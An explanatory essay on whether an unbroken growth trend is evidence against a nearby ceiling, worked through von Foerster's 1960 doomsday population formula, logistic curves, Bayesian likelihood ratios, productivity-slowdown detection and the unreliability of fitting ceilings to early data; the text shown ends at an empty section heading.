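# Whether "no slowdown so far" is evidence that a trend will continue, and how to reason about bottlenecks that have not yet appeared

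## The argument from "no slowdown yet" and the terms it needs

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by assuming that it will keep changing as it has so far. People often defend this assumption by pointing out that the trend has shown no sign of slowing. They use this defence in arguments about population, computing and, most heatedly at present, artificial intelligence. Critics usually reply that nothing grows forever. Both claims can be true of the same trend, so neither establishes how far ahead anyone can project it.

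### A forecast for 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and they fitted this curve to them:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

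N is the number of people and t is the date in years. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The decimal falls in mid-November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained in Gibbs's anniversary report, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), that the choice of day was a joke. Von Foerster's paper had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

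The curve fit the estimates well, with a typical gap (the root mean square deviation) of about 7% over two millennia in which population had grown more than tenfold. The three authors added that Charlemagne, using the formula and the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They answered those who expected famine to intervene by arguing that technology had kept people fed for over 100 generations, so one could be fairly confident that it would do so for three more.

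The growth rate peaked three years later, at 2.3% a year in 1963, and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. On 13 November 2026 the world held about 8.3 billion people. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection as 8.30 billion for 1 July, growing by 0.83% a year, while the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. Food did not run out. Cohen's explanation is that people chose to have fewer children, which the curve did not allow for.

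The curve took a long time to fail, though. When population growth peaked in 1963, the real rate was 2.3% a year and the curve implied only about 1.6%, so population was running ahead of the forecast. The real rate fell below the curve's rising rate during the 1970s, which may be why *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the end of that decade. But population was still above the curve, and slower growth took years to close the gap. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of schedule in 1994, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy only around 1993. For about thirty years, anyone who compared the number of people with the curve would have found no shortfall, although the percentage growth rate had been falling for most of that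 time. Even extra data barely changed the date at which the curve reaches infinity, which was 2030 when Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted the same type of curve to the years 1700 to 2000.

MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and still could not say for certain how seriously the authors meant the forecast. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that induction from past data fails for systems that can regulate themselves. The 1960 paper ends by urging families to have little more than two children. Its forecast was conditional on growth continuing as before, and that condition is the part worth studying.

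### The inference, and three things people conclude from it

Written out in steps, the argument from "no slowdown yet" runs like this:

1. The quantity has followed a regular pattern of growth for as long as anyone has measured it.
2. If a limit were close, growth would already have begun to slow.
3. Growth has not slowed.
4. Therefore no limit is close.
5. Therefore growth will continue as before.

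The two sides in a dispute can often agree on steps 1 and 3, which are matters of record. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which frequently goes unstated. The inference from step 4 to step 5 is also weaker than it looks, because a pattern can end without meeting a limit, as it did when parents began to want smaller families. Step 5 also includes no date. The popular rejoinder is that growth cannot go on for ever and this growth has gone on for a long time, so it must be about to stop. That argument has the same flaw, because its premises give no more reason to expect a stop next year than in 2060.

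Step 5 is vague, so people read different forecasts into it. The most modest is that the next step will be on trend. That forecast would have been fairly accurate in 1960. The curve gives about 3.6 billion people for 1974, when the world population reached 4 billion, so it was a tenth too low.

A bolder forecast is that the trend will last a long time. Someone who gives a trend a 95% chance of surviving each year, independently of the other years, should give it only a 36% chance of surviving twenty years in a row. The forecast of a long-lasting trend failed almost at once, because the growth rate turned in 1963.

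A forecast that the quantity will reach a particular level is different from a forecast of how long the trend will last, though people tend to treat them as the same claim. The formula gave a population of eight billion for late 2003. The population did reach that level, but the U.S. Census Bureau dates the milestone to 2023, long after the trend had broken. It has not reached the 17 billion that the formula gives for 2016. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about the trend and right about the level, provided the level is modest enough and a late arrival still counts.

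The choice of what to measure also matters. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) applies the same treatment as the 1960 forecast to world economic output from the year 1 to 1973, which puts an "economic doomsday", when output would become infinite, on Saturday 23 July 2005.

### Exponential and sigmoid growth

The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it increases in a given period. Growth is exponential when that percentage stays the same, so that the quantity doubles in equal intervals of time. Our World in Data points out that world population is not growing exponentially, because its growth rate has been falling for six decades. The 1960 curve was hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential growth because the doubling time shrinks, in this case to roughly half the time remaining before the fatal date. *Good news! The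 world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the curve's doubling time as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential and then levels off. The best-known sigmoid is the logistic curve, which goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Pierre Verhulst, who held that the exhaustion of resources must slow exponential growth and finally stop it. In symbols, with N for the quantity, K for the ceiling and r for the growth rate at the very start,

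growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

The bracket is an example of a damping function, a factor that sets how much growth is held back at each level. When N is tiny compared with the ceiling, K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost unhindered. The bracket falls to one half at half the ceiling and to zero at the ceiling. Von Foerster and his colleagues instead supposed that a larger population might grow faster, because people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate.

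The table follows two quantities that start at 1 and at first double every period. One is an exponential, and the other is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Period | Exponential | Its logarithm | Sigmoid | Its logarithm | Sigmoid's growth over the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 99% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.2 | 15.8 | 1.2 | 97% |
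| 6 | 64 | 1.8 | 60 | 1.8 | 89% |
| 8 | 256 | 2.4 | 204 | 2.3 | 66% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 506 | 2.7 | 33% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.6 | 804 | 2.9 | 11% |

The logarithm columns give the height of each point on a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications. The exponential rises by 0.6 every two periods, so it forms a straight line. A lasting fall in the growth rate shows up as a bend. The same fall is easy to miss on an ordinary chart, because the sigmoid keeps getting steeper until about period 10, when it reaches half its ceiling. The percentage growth rate has already dropped by two thirds by this turning point, after which the absolute increase per period starts to shrink.

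At period 6, the sigmoid is at 60 and the exponential at 64. This 6% gap is smaller than the typical error in the 1960 population fit. With data that rough, an observer could hardly tell unlimited exponential growth from a sigmoid with room for only four more doublings.

### Ceilings, bottlenecks and slowdowns

Arguments about trends often go wrong because people use "limit" to mean several things. A ceiling is the level at which growth stops. A bottleneck is an input or step whose limited capacity holds back the whole process. A slowdown is a lasting fall in the percentage growth rate, and it is the only one of the three that a chart of past growth can show directly.

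Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves a day, doubles its sales every year, and has one oven that can bake 1,000 loaves a day. The oven is a latent bottleneck. It has headroom for a little over three more doublings, and until then the sales figures may show no sign of it. Once customers want more than 1,000 loaves a day, the oven binds and sales stop growing. Whether 1,000 is a ceiling depends on whether the baker can buy another oven. If one arrives within a month, the bottleneck will have caused a pause too short to notice on a ten-year chart.

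World population is the opposite case. Its growth rate has been falling for sixty years, although population has not reached a ceiling and no input has obviously run short, since wanting fewer children is not a shortage. Someone in 1960 could have listed food, land and minerals as possible bottlenecks, correctly predicted that none of them would stop growth before 2026, and still got the trend wrong. "Nobody has found a bottleneck" and "growth has not slowed" are separate pieces of evidence, so each needs its own support.

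### Weighing the evidence with odds

Step 2 of the argument is a claim about what one would expect to see if a limit were close. Bayes' rule gives a way of putting a number on such claims. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable one hypothesis seemed relative to another before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is.

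Suppose a householder hears scratching in the kitchen and puts the odds that there is a mouse at 2 to 1. She leaves out some cheese overnight and finds it untouched in the morning. If a mouse would ignore the cheese on three nights out of ten, and cheese in a kitchen without mice is never touched, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 1, or 0.3. The odds fall to 0.6 to 1, which takes the probability of a mouse from 67% down to 38%. If the local mice are instead well fed and ignore cheese on nine nights out of ten, the ratio is 0.9, the odds are 1.8 to 1, and the probability is still 64%. The untouched cheese is weaker evidence in the second case because a mouse would have been less likely to eat it.

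A missing slowdown is evidence in the same way as the missing bite. It counts heavily against a nearby ceiling if such a ceiling would probably have slowed growth by now, and hardly at all if growth would have looked steady either way, as it nearly did at period 6 of the table. The prior also matters, because two people who agree on the likelihood ratio can still reach very different conclusions if one had good independent reasons to expect a limit and the other had none.

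By the same rule, "nothing grows for ever" is not evidence about when a particular trend will end. Every growth trend in a finite world must end. For example, three billion people increasing by 2.3% a year would, after a thousand years, number about 150,000 for every square metre of land. But this is equally true whether a given trend ends next year or in fifty years, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1 and the odds don't change. To change the odds, sceptics and optimists alike need evidence that bears on the date.

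Forecasters still disagree about when population growth will stop and at what level, and even a long slowdown can leave both questions open. Yakovenko predicts that world population will peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion. United Nations figures have already passed that number, though the World Bank series behind the prediction is slightly lower. The U.S. Census Bureau projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

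## How far an unbroken trend shifts the odds against a ceiling

Under fairly mild conditions, the absence of a slowdown is evidence against a ceiling, but that evidence can be extremely weak if the ceiling is even a few doublings away. Someone who expects a trend to end can argue that steady growth so far does not rule out a ceiling, because absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, recalls that Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used this slogan about the weapons that UN inspectors had failed to find in Iraq, and that the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. Others reply that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, which is right under those mild conditions but leaves out how strong the evidence is.

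### The proof and its conditions

Let C be the hypothesis that the trend has a ceiling nearby, and let S be the observation of a slowdown. If a slowdown would favour a ceiling, it must be more probable with a ceiling than without one:

P(S | C) > P(S | no C)

Here P(S | C) means the probability of S if C is true. An observer either sees a slowdown or does not, so under each hypothesis the two probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality:

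P(no S | C) < P(no S | no C)

Steady growth is less probable with a ceiling nearby than without one, so observing it lowers the odds of a nearby ceiling. If a slowdown would have supported a prediction of a ceiling, steady growth counts against that prediction.

How far steady growth lowers the probability of a ceiling depends on how likely a ceiling would have been to slow growth visibly by now. Suppose someone thinks a nearby ceiling is as likely as not, and expects random noise to produce a false slowdown one time in ten if there is no ceiling. If a ceiling would have had an 80% chance of slowing growth visibly by now, steady growth has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 0.22, and the probability of a ceiling drops from 50% to 18%. If a ceiling would have had only a 20% chance of doing so, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 0.89, and the probability drops only to 47%. A slowdown would then have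 raised it to 67%, so the observer faced a small chance of a large revision upwards and a large chance of a small one downwards.

Stephens lists three conditions for this kind of reasoning. The observer must not already be certain of the hypothesis, the sign must be more probable if the hypothesis is true, and the observer must take account of everything else they know. His example is a cabin in the snow. A lack of bear tracks is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but not if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying there. Likewise, an unbroken growth trend is not evidence against a slowdown if the company publishes only its best quarters. Stephens adds that somebody must have looked. A person who stays in bed sees no tracks whether or not a bear came, just as a person with no measurements since 2023 can't cite the lack of a slowdown since then. How long and how well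 people have searched also matters, as Dellsén points out in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* when discussing scientific theories with no known competitor.

Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, seems to have broken the rule in 1942. He told a congressional committee that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign, because it suggested that a coordinated attack was coming. If sabotage would have been evidence of a secret organisation, its absence could not also be evidence of one. Warren may have meant the narrower, consistent claim that quiet makes a disciplined organisation more likely relative to an undisciplined one.

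Steady growth can make an abrupt ceiling more probable even as it makes a nearby ceiling less probable overall. Suppose we start by giving a probability of one third each to no nearby ceiling, to a ceiling that slows growth gradually, and to one that stops it abruptly, as the bakery's oven did. If a gradual ceiling would have visibly slowed growth by now nine times out of ten, and an abrupt one would give no warning, steady growth cuts the probability of the gradual ceiling to 5% and raises the other two to 48% each. The probability of a nearby ceiling of either sort falls from 67% to 52%.

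The philosopher Elliott Sober accepted the proof and charitably read the popular slogan as meaning that absence is usually very weak evidence. His main example was the search for fossils intermediate between two living species. Such a fossil would support the view that the species have a common ancestor, so failing to find one must count against that view, but only slightly. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, replied that the deeper problem is that nobody can agree on how slight the effect is. Finding an intermediate fossil proves that the animal existed, whatever one thinks about the chances of fossilisation, because an animal that never lived leaves no fossils. The chance of failing to find a fossil of a real animal depends on where it lived, what ate it and where the expedition dug, and experts may differ on every point. They will agree that the failure lowers the odds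 that the animal existed, but they can't say whether it probably never existed or whether they haven't looked nearly enough.

Strevens calls such evidence subjective and suggests that the slogan's defenders want science to ignore it. He offers this as an interpretation of their view and concedes that it may go too far. It surely does for forecasting, where a person has to give some probability to a ceiling whether or not experts agree on the likelihoods. But he is right that the evidence is subjective when the dispute is about a trend. A slowdown is less decisive than a fossil, since growth can dip for a year by chance. And how strongly steady growth counts against a ceiling depends on assumptions about noise and the shape of the curve that reasonable people may not share.

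### The sums for three ceilings

Suppose a quantity doubles at regular intervals, an analyst measures it once per doubling, and her latest five measurements lie exactly on the exponential. Her measurement errors are independent and normally distributed in natural logarithms, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so a typical measurement is off by about a third. Assume for now that she also knows the growth rate and the starting level.

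The rival hypothesis is a logistic curve that starts in the same way. When the exponential stands at x, the logistic curve stands at x ÷ (1 + x/K), where K is the ceiling. In natural logarithms the logistic curve therefore lies below the exponential by

gap = ln(1 + level/ceiling)

where "level" is the exponential's. Under a normal distribution, the probability of an error of size d is proportional to e^(−d²/2σ²). Here σ is 0.3, so 2σ² is 0.18. The exponential fits each measurement perfectly and the logistic curve misses it by the gap, which gives a likelihood ratio of e^(gap²/0.18) in favour of the exponential. The ratios for independent measurements multiply, so the exponents add:

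likelihood ratio = e^(sum of squared gaps ÷ 0.18)

| Ceiling | Gaps, from the latest measurement backwards | Sum of squared gaps | Sum ÷ 0.18 | Ratio in favour of no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the level now reached | 0.693, 0.405, 0.223, 0.118, 0.061 | 0.712 | 3.96 | 52 to 1 |
| At twice that level | 0.405, 0.223, 0.118, 0.061, 0.031 | 0.233 | 1.29 | 3.6 to 1 |
| At ten times that level | 0.095, 0.049, 0.025, 0.012, 0.006 | 0.0123 | 0.068 | 1.07 to 1 |

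If someone initially thought a ceiling at the present level was as likely as no ceiling, the unbroken trend should lower their probability for that ceiling from 50% to about 2%. For a ceiling at ten times the present level, a little over three doublings away, the probability would fall from 50% to 48%.

The length of the record contributes very little here, though people often stress it. In the first row, the latest measurement alone gives a ratio of 14 to 1, the one before it gives 2.5 to 1, and the other three together give less than 1.5 to 1. Adding infinitely many older measurements would raise the combined ratio only from 52.3 to 52.7. Precision matters far more. If the noise were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the exponents would be nine times as large, and the evidence against a ceiling at twice the present level would exceed 100,000 to 1. The evidence against a ceiling at ten times the present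 level would still be only 1.8 to 1.

Steady growth gives little evidence against a ceiling until the quantity gets close to it, and then the evidence builds quickly. Suppose a ceiling is at twice the present level. If the quantity doubles once more on trend, it reaches that ceiling, and the ratio against the ceiling rises from 3.6 to 52.

Someone might start with a probability of 25% for each of four hypotheses: no ceiling in sight, and a ceiling at one, two or ten times the present level. The same five measurements would change these to 45%, 1%, 12% and 42%. The probability lost by the two nearer ceilings is split almost equally between no ceiling and the distant one. A ceiling of some kind is therefore still more likely than not, at 55%.

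Real measurements don't fall exactly on a line. If there is no ceiling and the measurements scatter around the exponential as expected, the ratio in the first row will still centre on 52, but about a third of the time it will fall outside the range from 3 to 870. The multiplication also assumes that the errors are independent. If one mistake inflates both of the latest figures, they provide little more evidence than a single measurement.

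### When the growth rate is also uncertain

The three ratios depend most on the assumption that the analyst knows the growth rate. In practice she has to estimate it from the same measurements, which weakens all three. A logistic curve that begins with faster growth and starts to flatten within the period of the data can have about the same average slope as the steady exponential. She can then distinguish the two only by the logistic curve's bend, and noise can easily hide a slight bend.

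With only five measurements, much of the evidence is lost if the analyst may pick both the starting level and the initial growth rate to suit the logistic curve. The best fit with a ceiling at the present level then begins at about 160% growth per period instead of 100%, and the ratio against that ceiling falls from 52 to about 2. For a ceiling at twice the present level, the ratio falls from 3.6 to about 1.2, and for the distant ceiling it is practically 1. Two analysts could therefore agree that the same data count against a nearby ceiling but differ by a factor of 25 on how strongly.

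A long record helps here because measurements from far below any plausible ceiling help pin down the initial growth rate. This restores some of the evidence's lost strength, provided that the rate would have stayed constant without a ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes the general difficulty that data on growth carry little information about the damping term, and vice versa. Damping functions other than the logistic would give different ratios.

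### No slowdown, and no slowdown detected

Most people who hear about a trend learn only that nobody has detected a slowdown, which is weaker evidence than the measurements themselves. Suppose again that the analyst knows the growth rate, but that she reports a slowdown only if her latest measurement falls more than two standard deviations below the exponential. She would report no slowdown 98% of the time if there were no ceiling, 38% of the time with a ceiling at the present level, 74% with one at twice that level and 95% with one at ten times that level. The absence of a reported slowdown therefore favours "no ceiling" over these three ceilings by only 2.6 to 1, 1.3 to 1 and 1.02 to 1, respectively. Someone who knew only that she had reported no slowdown would be wrong to claim the 52 to 1.

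Statisticians usually have this gap in mind when they say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Altman and Bland (1995) used the phrase as the title of a paper warning medical researchers against misreading findings that are not statistically significant. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. *Replication of null results* points out that a study with 80% power will still miss a real effect 20% of the time, and that the lower the power, the more ambiguous the failure to find an effect. The analyst's alarm has 62% power against a ceiling at the present level and 26% against one at twice that level.

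In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) recommends methods that test for absence directly, including confidence intervals, which give the range of values compatible with the data. For a trend, this would mean reporting how large a slowdown could have gone undetected. For example, if two successive measurements show an exact doubling and each has noise of 0.3, the 95% interval for growth in that period runs from a fall of 13% to a rise of about 360%. Those two measurements alone are not enough to conclude that growth is as fast as ever.

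In one example from the US economy, labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s and by about 1.5% in the 1970s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates of the long-run trend that the President's Council of Economic Advisers published at the time.

| Year of the estimate | Council's estimate of trend growth |
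|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8% |
| 1971 | 2.8% |
| 1974 | 2.4% |
| 1977 | 2.1% |
| 1978 | 2.1% |
| 1979 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 1.5% |

Edge and colleagues conclude that economists recognised the slowdown gradually and took about five years to see its full size. Academic economists did not begin to agree on it until the late 1970s.

The economists had a hard problem. Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that its standard deviation is about as large as the shift they were trying to detect. Quarterly figures are worse: Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, found that in 43% of quarters since 1947 the annualised rate had been either above 5% or below zero. Edge and colleagues show that a simple rule reproduces the forecasters' behaviour well:

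new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

The rule is a version of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing trend from noisy data. If the true rate drops from 3% to 1.5% overnight, an observer who applies the rule will take nearly six years, on average, to move the estimate halfway to the new rate. After ten years the estimate will still be about 1.9%. A multiplier larger than 0.115 would detect the shift sooner but would also respond more to noise. When Edge and colleagues tried one, the estimates fluctuated more than the real forecasts had.

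Forecasters are just as slow to notice good news. Productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, but published estimates of its trend changed little until 1999 and jumped in 2000, partly because the early figures were wrong. The data available in January 1997 put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.7%, and by January 2000 revisions had raised this to 2.7%. The acceleration was absent from the earlier data, so even an analyst with perfect methods would have missed it.

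Better methods can shorten the delay. Kahn and Rich built a model to detect shifts in trend productivity growth. It also uses data on wages and consumer spending, which should follow the same long-run trend as productivity, and they found that it would have detected the acceleration of the 1990s within two years. In November 2006 the model indicated that the trend remained strong. But *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) estimates that US business-sector productivity grew 3.22% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.33% a year from 2004 to 2015. On that dating, the slowdown had begun about two years before the November 2006 result.

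A significant slowdown can go unnoticed. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, studies a fall of 0.3 percentage points in quarterly growth that was hard to detect as it happened. It estimates that without that fall, output per person would have been about 45% higher by 2016. People who watch a quantity's level and ignore its growth rate may take even longer to notice a slowdown, as the 1960 population curve showed.

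### Trends that people cite because they are unbroken

So far this section has treated the trend as if it had been picked at random. In real arguments, people often mention a trend because it hasn't broken. The astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrated this kind of selection in 1939 with a man who studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh, and who concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Smaller creatures would have slipped through, so his catch would have looked the same whether or not the sea was full of them. Similarly, anyone who judges how long trends last from the unbroken ones that people cite will miss the trends that broke.

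A cited trend's record can still be evidence against a nearby ceiling, even if someone chose the trend because it was unbroken. Suppose that half of a hundred separate trends have a ceiling nearby. Of those fifty, 80% have slowed visibly, which leaves ten that look unbroken. Of the other fifty, 10% have had a misleading dip, which leaves 45. If someone cites any one of these 55 unbroken trends, the probability that it has a nearby ceiling is 10 ÷ 55, or 18%, the same as for a trend chosen in advance that then turned out to be unbroken. The mistake is to forget the other 45 trends, which slowed or dipped, and to infer from the unbroken ones that trends of this sort always continue. This distorts the prior, even when the likelihood ratio for the cited trend is sound.

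Choosing among several measures of the same activity does more harm, because it lowers the likelihood ratio itself. With the same probabilities as before, a measure looks unbroken 20% of the time if a ceiling is near and 90% of the time if not, so a single measure chosen in advance gives a ratio of 4.5 to 1 against a ceiling. If an enthusiast instead looks through five independent measures and shows only one that looks unbroken, the ratio drops to 1.5 to 1, because the chance of finding at least one is 67% with a nearby ceiling and almost 100% without. With twenty measures the ratio is 1.01 to 1, and the unbroken chart is practically worthless as evidence. Measures of the same thing tend to share their errors, so in real cases the damage is usually smaller. But the enthusiast can also choose the starting date, the units and which points to leave out, and each of these choices acts like an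 extra measure.

People who announce a slowdown have the same temptation. Even if growth is perfectly steady, a sceptic who checks twenty independent measures, each with a 10% chance of a false dip, has an 88% chance of finding at least one. Checking more measures raises that chance.

The best correction is to choose the measure before looking at the result. If it is too late for that, a reader can check the other measures the author could have used. A reader can also give most weight to measurements made after the trend became well known, since those measurements can't have influenced the choice of trend. In the worked example with a known growth rate, the latest two measurements account for a ratio of 36 to 1 out of the 52 to 1 against a ceiling at the present level, so most of the evidence would remain if people had singled out that trend before its last two doublings.

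Failed extrapolations need the same caution. Von Foerster's forecast is a memorable failure because it gave an exact date and the trend broke decades earlier. It shows how an extrapolation can go wrong, but estimating how often extrapolations fail would require a list of trends chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out.

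## Why early data say little about where growth stops

The odds in the previous section assumed that growth slows along a logistic curve. If growth can slow in other ways, even a large number of exact early measurements may carry no information about the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues explain why by separating what drives growth from what holds it back.

### The damping function

They write growth as

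y′ = k × H(y) × y

where y is the quantity, y′ is its increase per unit of time, and k is its growth rate at the very start. H is the damping function, which falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches the ceiling, L. Dividing both sides by k × y shows that H(y) is just the growth rate at level y as a fraction of the initial growth rate. An observer can therefore work out H for levels that the quantity has already passed, and for no others. Early on, H is close to 1 at every level reached so far, so the data give a good estimate of k. The ceiling is the level at which H reaches 0, and no early measurement comes from anywhere near it.

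Extending H beyond the observed data requires an assumption about its shape. The logistic curve assumes a straight line, H = 1 − y/L. If that is right, the first slight fall in the growth rate gives the slope of the line, and the slope gives the level at which the line reaches zero. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes an epidemic in which the line would be straight because everyone has the same number of friends, picked at random from the whole population. Once half the population has caught the disease, half the friends an infected person meets have already had it, and the growth rate is half what it was at the start. In real epidemics, friends tend to know each other, some people have far more friends than others, and people change their behaviour, so there is no particular reason for the line to stay straight.

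Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which early data are useless for finding the ceiling:

H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Below half the ceiling, the second number is more than 1, so H is 1 and growth is exactly exponential. Above half the ceiling, H falls in a straight line to zero at L. The table compares a logistic curve with two quantities that follow this rule. All three start at 1 and at first double every period.

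| Period | Sudden damping, ceiling 128 | Sudden damping, ceiling 2,048 | Logistic, ceiling 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 43 |
| 7 | 102 | 128 | 64 |
| 8 | 120 | 256 | 86 |
| 9 | 126 | 512 | 103 |
| 10 | 127.5 | 1,024 | 114 |

The first two quantities are identical up to period 6. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from those six periods would not show whether the ceiling was 128, 2,048 or two million. The first quantity then grows by 60%, 18% and 5% in the next three periods. Its growth rate starts to fall only at its turning point, in period 6, so a slowdown gives no early warning of that point. The logistic curve with the same ceiling is already a third below the exponential by period 6.

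In the previous section, five measurements on trend gave odds of 52 to 1 against a ceiling at the level now reached, but that assumed growth slows gradually, along a logistic curve. If growth slows suddenly, such a ceiling should put only the latest of the five measurements below the exponential, by 0.22 in natural logarithms, and the odds drop to 1.3 to 1. For a sudden slowdown at twice the present level, the odds are exactly 1 to 1, so the measurements are no evidence either way.

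Sandberg and colleagues regard formulas with a kink like this as crude approximations to many real cases. One such case is the bakery with one oven, and another is a new technology that spreads first among enthusiasts and only later among everyone else. Early sales come entirely from the enthusiasts, so they carry no information about everyone else if the two groups behave differently. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two contagions in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. In one simulation, everybody became infectious after a day. In the other, the groups had different levels of immunity and one of them took ten days to become infectious. The case counts were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

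Even data that run up to the turning point don't show where growth will stop. Sandberg and colleagues draw four curves that are identical until they reach a level of 0.5, where all four turn. After that, the curves differ only in how steeply H falls, yet their ceilings range from 0.67 to 1.

### Three perfect points

The logistic curve seems to escape this problem, because three exact measurements determine it completely. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, prove this for three equally spaced measurements y₁, y₂ and y₃, and give the formula:

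slowing = y₂/y₃ − y₁/y₂

ceiling = y₁ + (y₂ − y₁)² ÷ (y₂ × slowing)

If growth is steady, the two fractions in the first line are equal and the slowing is zero. If growth speeds up, the slowing is negative and no logistic curve fits. Early in a logistic curve, the slowing is positive but tiny. Because the formula divides by the slowing, a very small error can then have an enormous effect on the estimate of where growth stops.

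The logistic curve in this report's first table has a ceiling of 1,000 and values of 1.0, 4.0 and 15.8 in periods 0, 2 and 4, correct to one decimal place. Putting these rounded values into the formula gives an estimated ceiling of about 710. Changing the third value to 15.7 lowers the estimate to about 470, while changing it to 15.9 raises the estimate to about 1,430, and at 16.0 the formula gives no ceiling.

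Prasse and colleagues calculate how much the formula magnifies measurement errors. In their example, halfway in time to the turning point, the quantity is at about 8% of its ceiling, and an error in the last measurement causes an error more than a hundred times as large, in absolute terms, in the estimated ceiling. Overstating that measurement by 1% raises the estimated ceiling by 35%, and understating it by 1% lowers the estimate by 21%. These figures are a best case because they assume the other two measurements are perfect. The estimated growth rate is much less sensitive to such errors.

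More data and careful statistics can reduce the effect of noise, but a worse problem remains because nobody has shown that the process is logistic. Fitting software will still return a ceiling and a margin of error, but that margin accounts for noise in the measurements and is calculated on the assumption that the straight-line damping is correct. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty" because the precision comes from the choice of curve. An analyst who fitted several families of curve to the same early data could get several precise ceilings that disagree.

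### How well fits do when the model is right

Simulations can test how well curve fitting estimates a ceiling, because the true ceiling is known. Sandberg and colleagues sampled five points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, all before its turning point, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They estimated the ceiling from those points and repeated the exercise 500 times. When the initial growth rate was unknown, the estimates averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true growth rate, the estimates averaged 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

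These averages make the method look more accurate than it is. The true values at the first three sampling times are all smaller than the typical noise, so nearly all the information comes from the last two points. The method also started with every ceiling between 0 and 2 equally likely. That range is centred on the right answer, so a forecaster who ignored the data and reported its middle would have been exactly right every time. The exercise does suggest that knowing the growth rate reduces the average error, but it is poor evidence that anyone could estimate a ceiling without already knowing its rough size. Sandberg and colleagues also warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than in the average.

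Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, ran a more thorough test. One of their models is a logistic curve with an extra parameter that lets early growth be a little slower than exponential. They used it to simulate an epidemic with a final size of 20,000 cases, then applied the fitting procedure to records ranging from 20 to 90 time units long. For each length and each of three kinds of noise, they generated 500 noisy data sets and calculated a 95% confidence interval for every parameter.

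The final size was the hardest parameter to estimate. The upper end of its interval was typically more than ten times the lower end until the record was 50 to 60 units long, when the epidemic was near or past its peak. The growth rate and the extra parameter could be estimated well before the peak was reached. In the noisier settings, uncertainty about the final size could increase as growth began to slow, and it fell sharply only once the record included some of the decline.

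This too was a best case, because the fitted curve belonged to the family that had generated the data. Even so, narrow intervals were not always trustworthy. Across all the models Karami and colleagues tried, 104 of 135 estimates had narrow intervals by the end of the longest record, but 27 of those 104 contained the true value less than 90% of the time. For the real influenza epidemic of 1918 in San Francisco, they used the total from the whole epidemic to restrict the final size to between 28,310 and 30,000 cases, rather than relying on the early data to estimate it.

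### Why fitted curves put the end near the present

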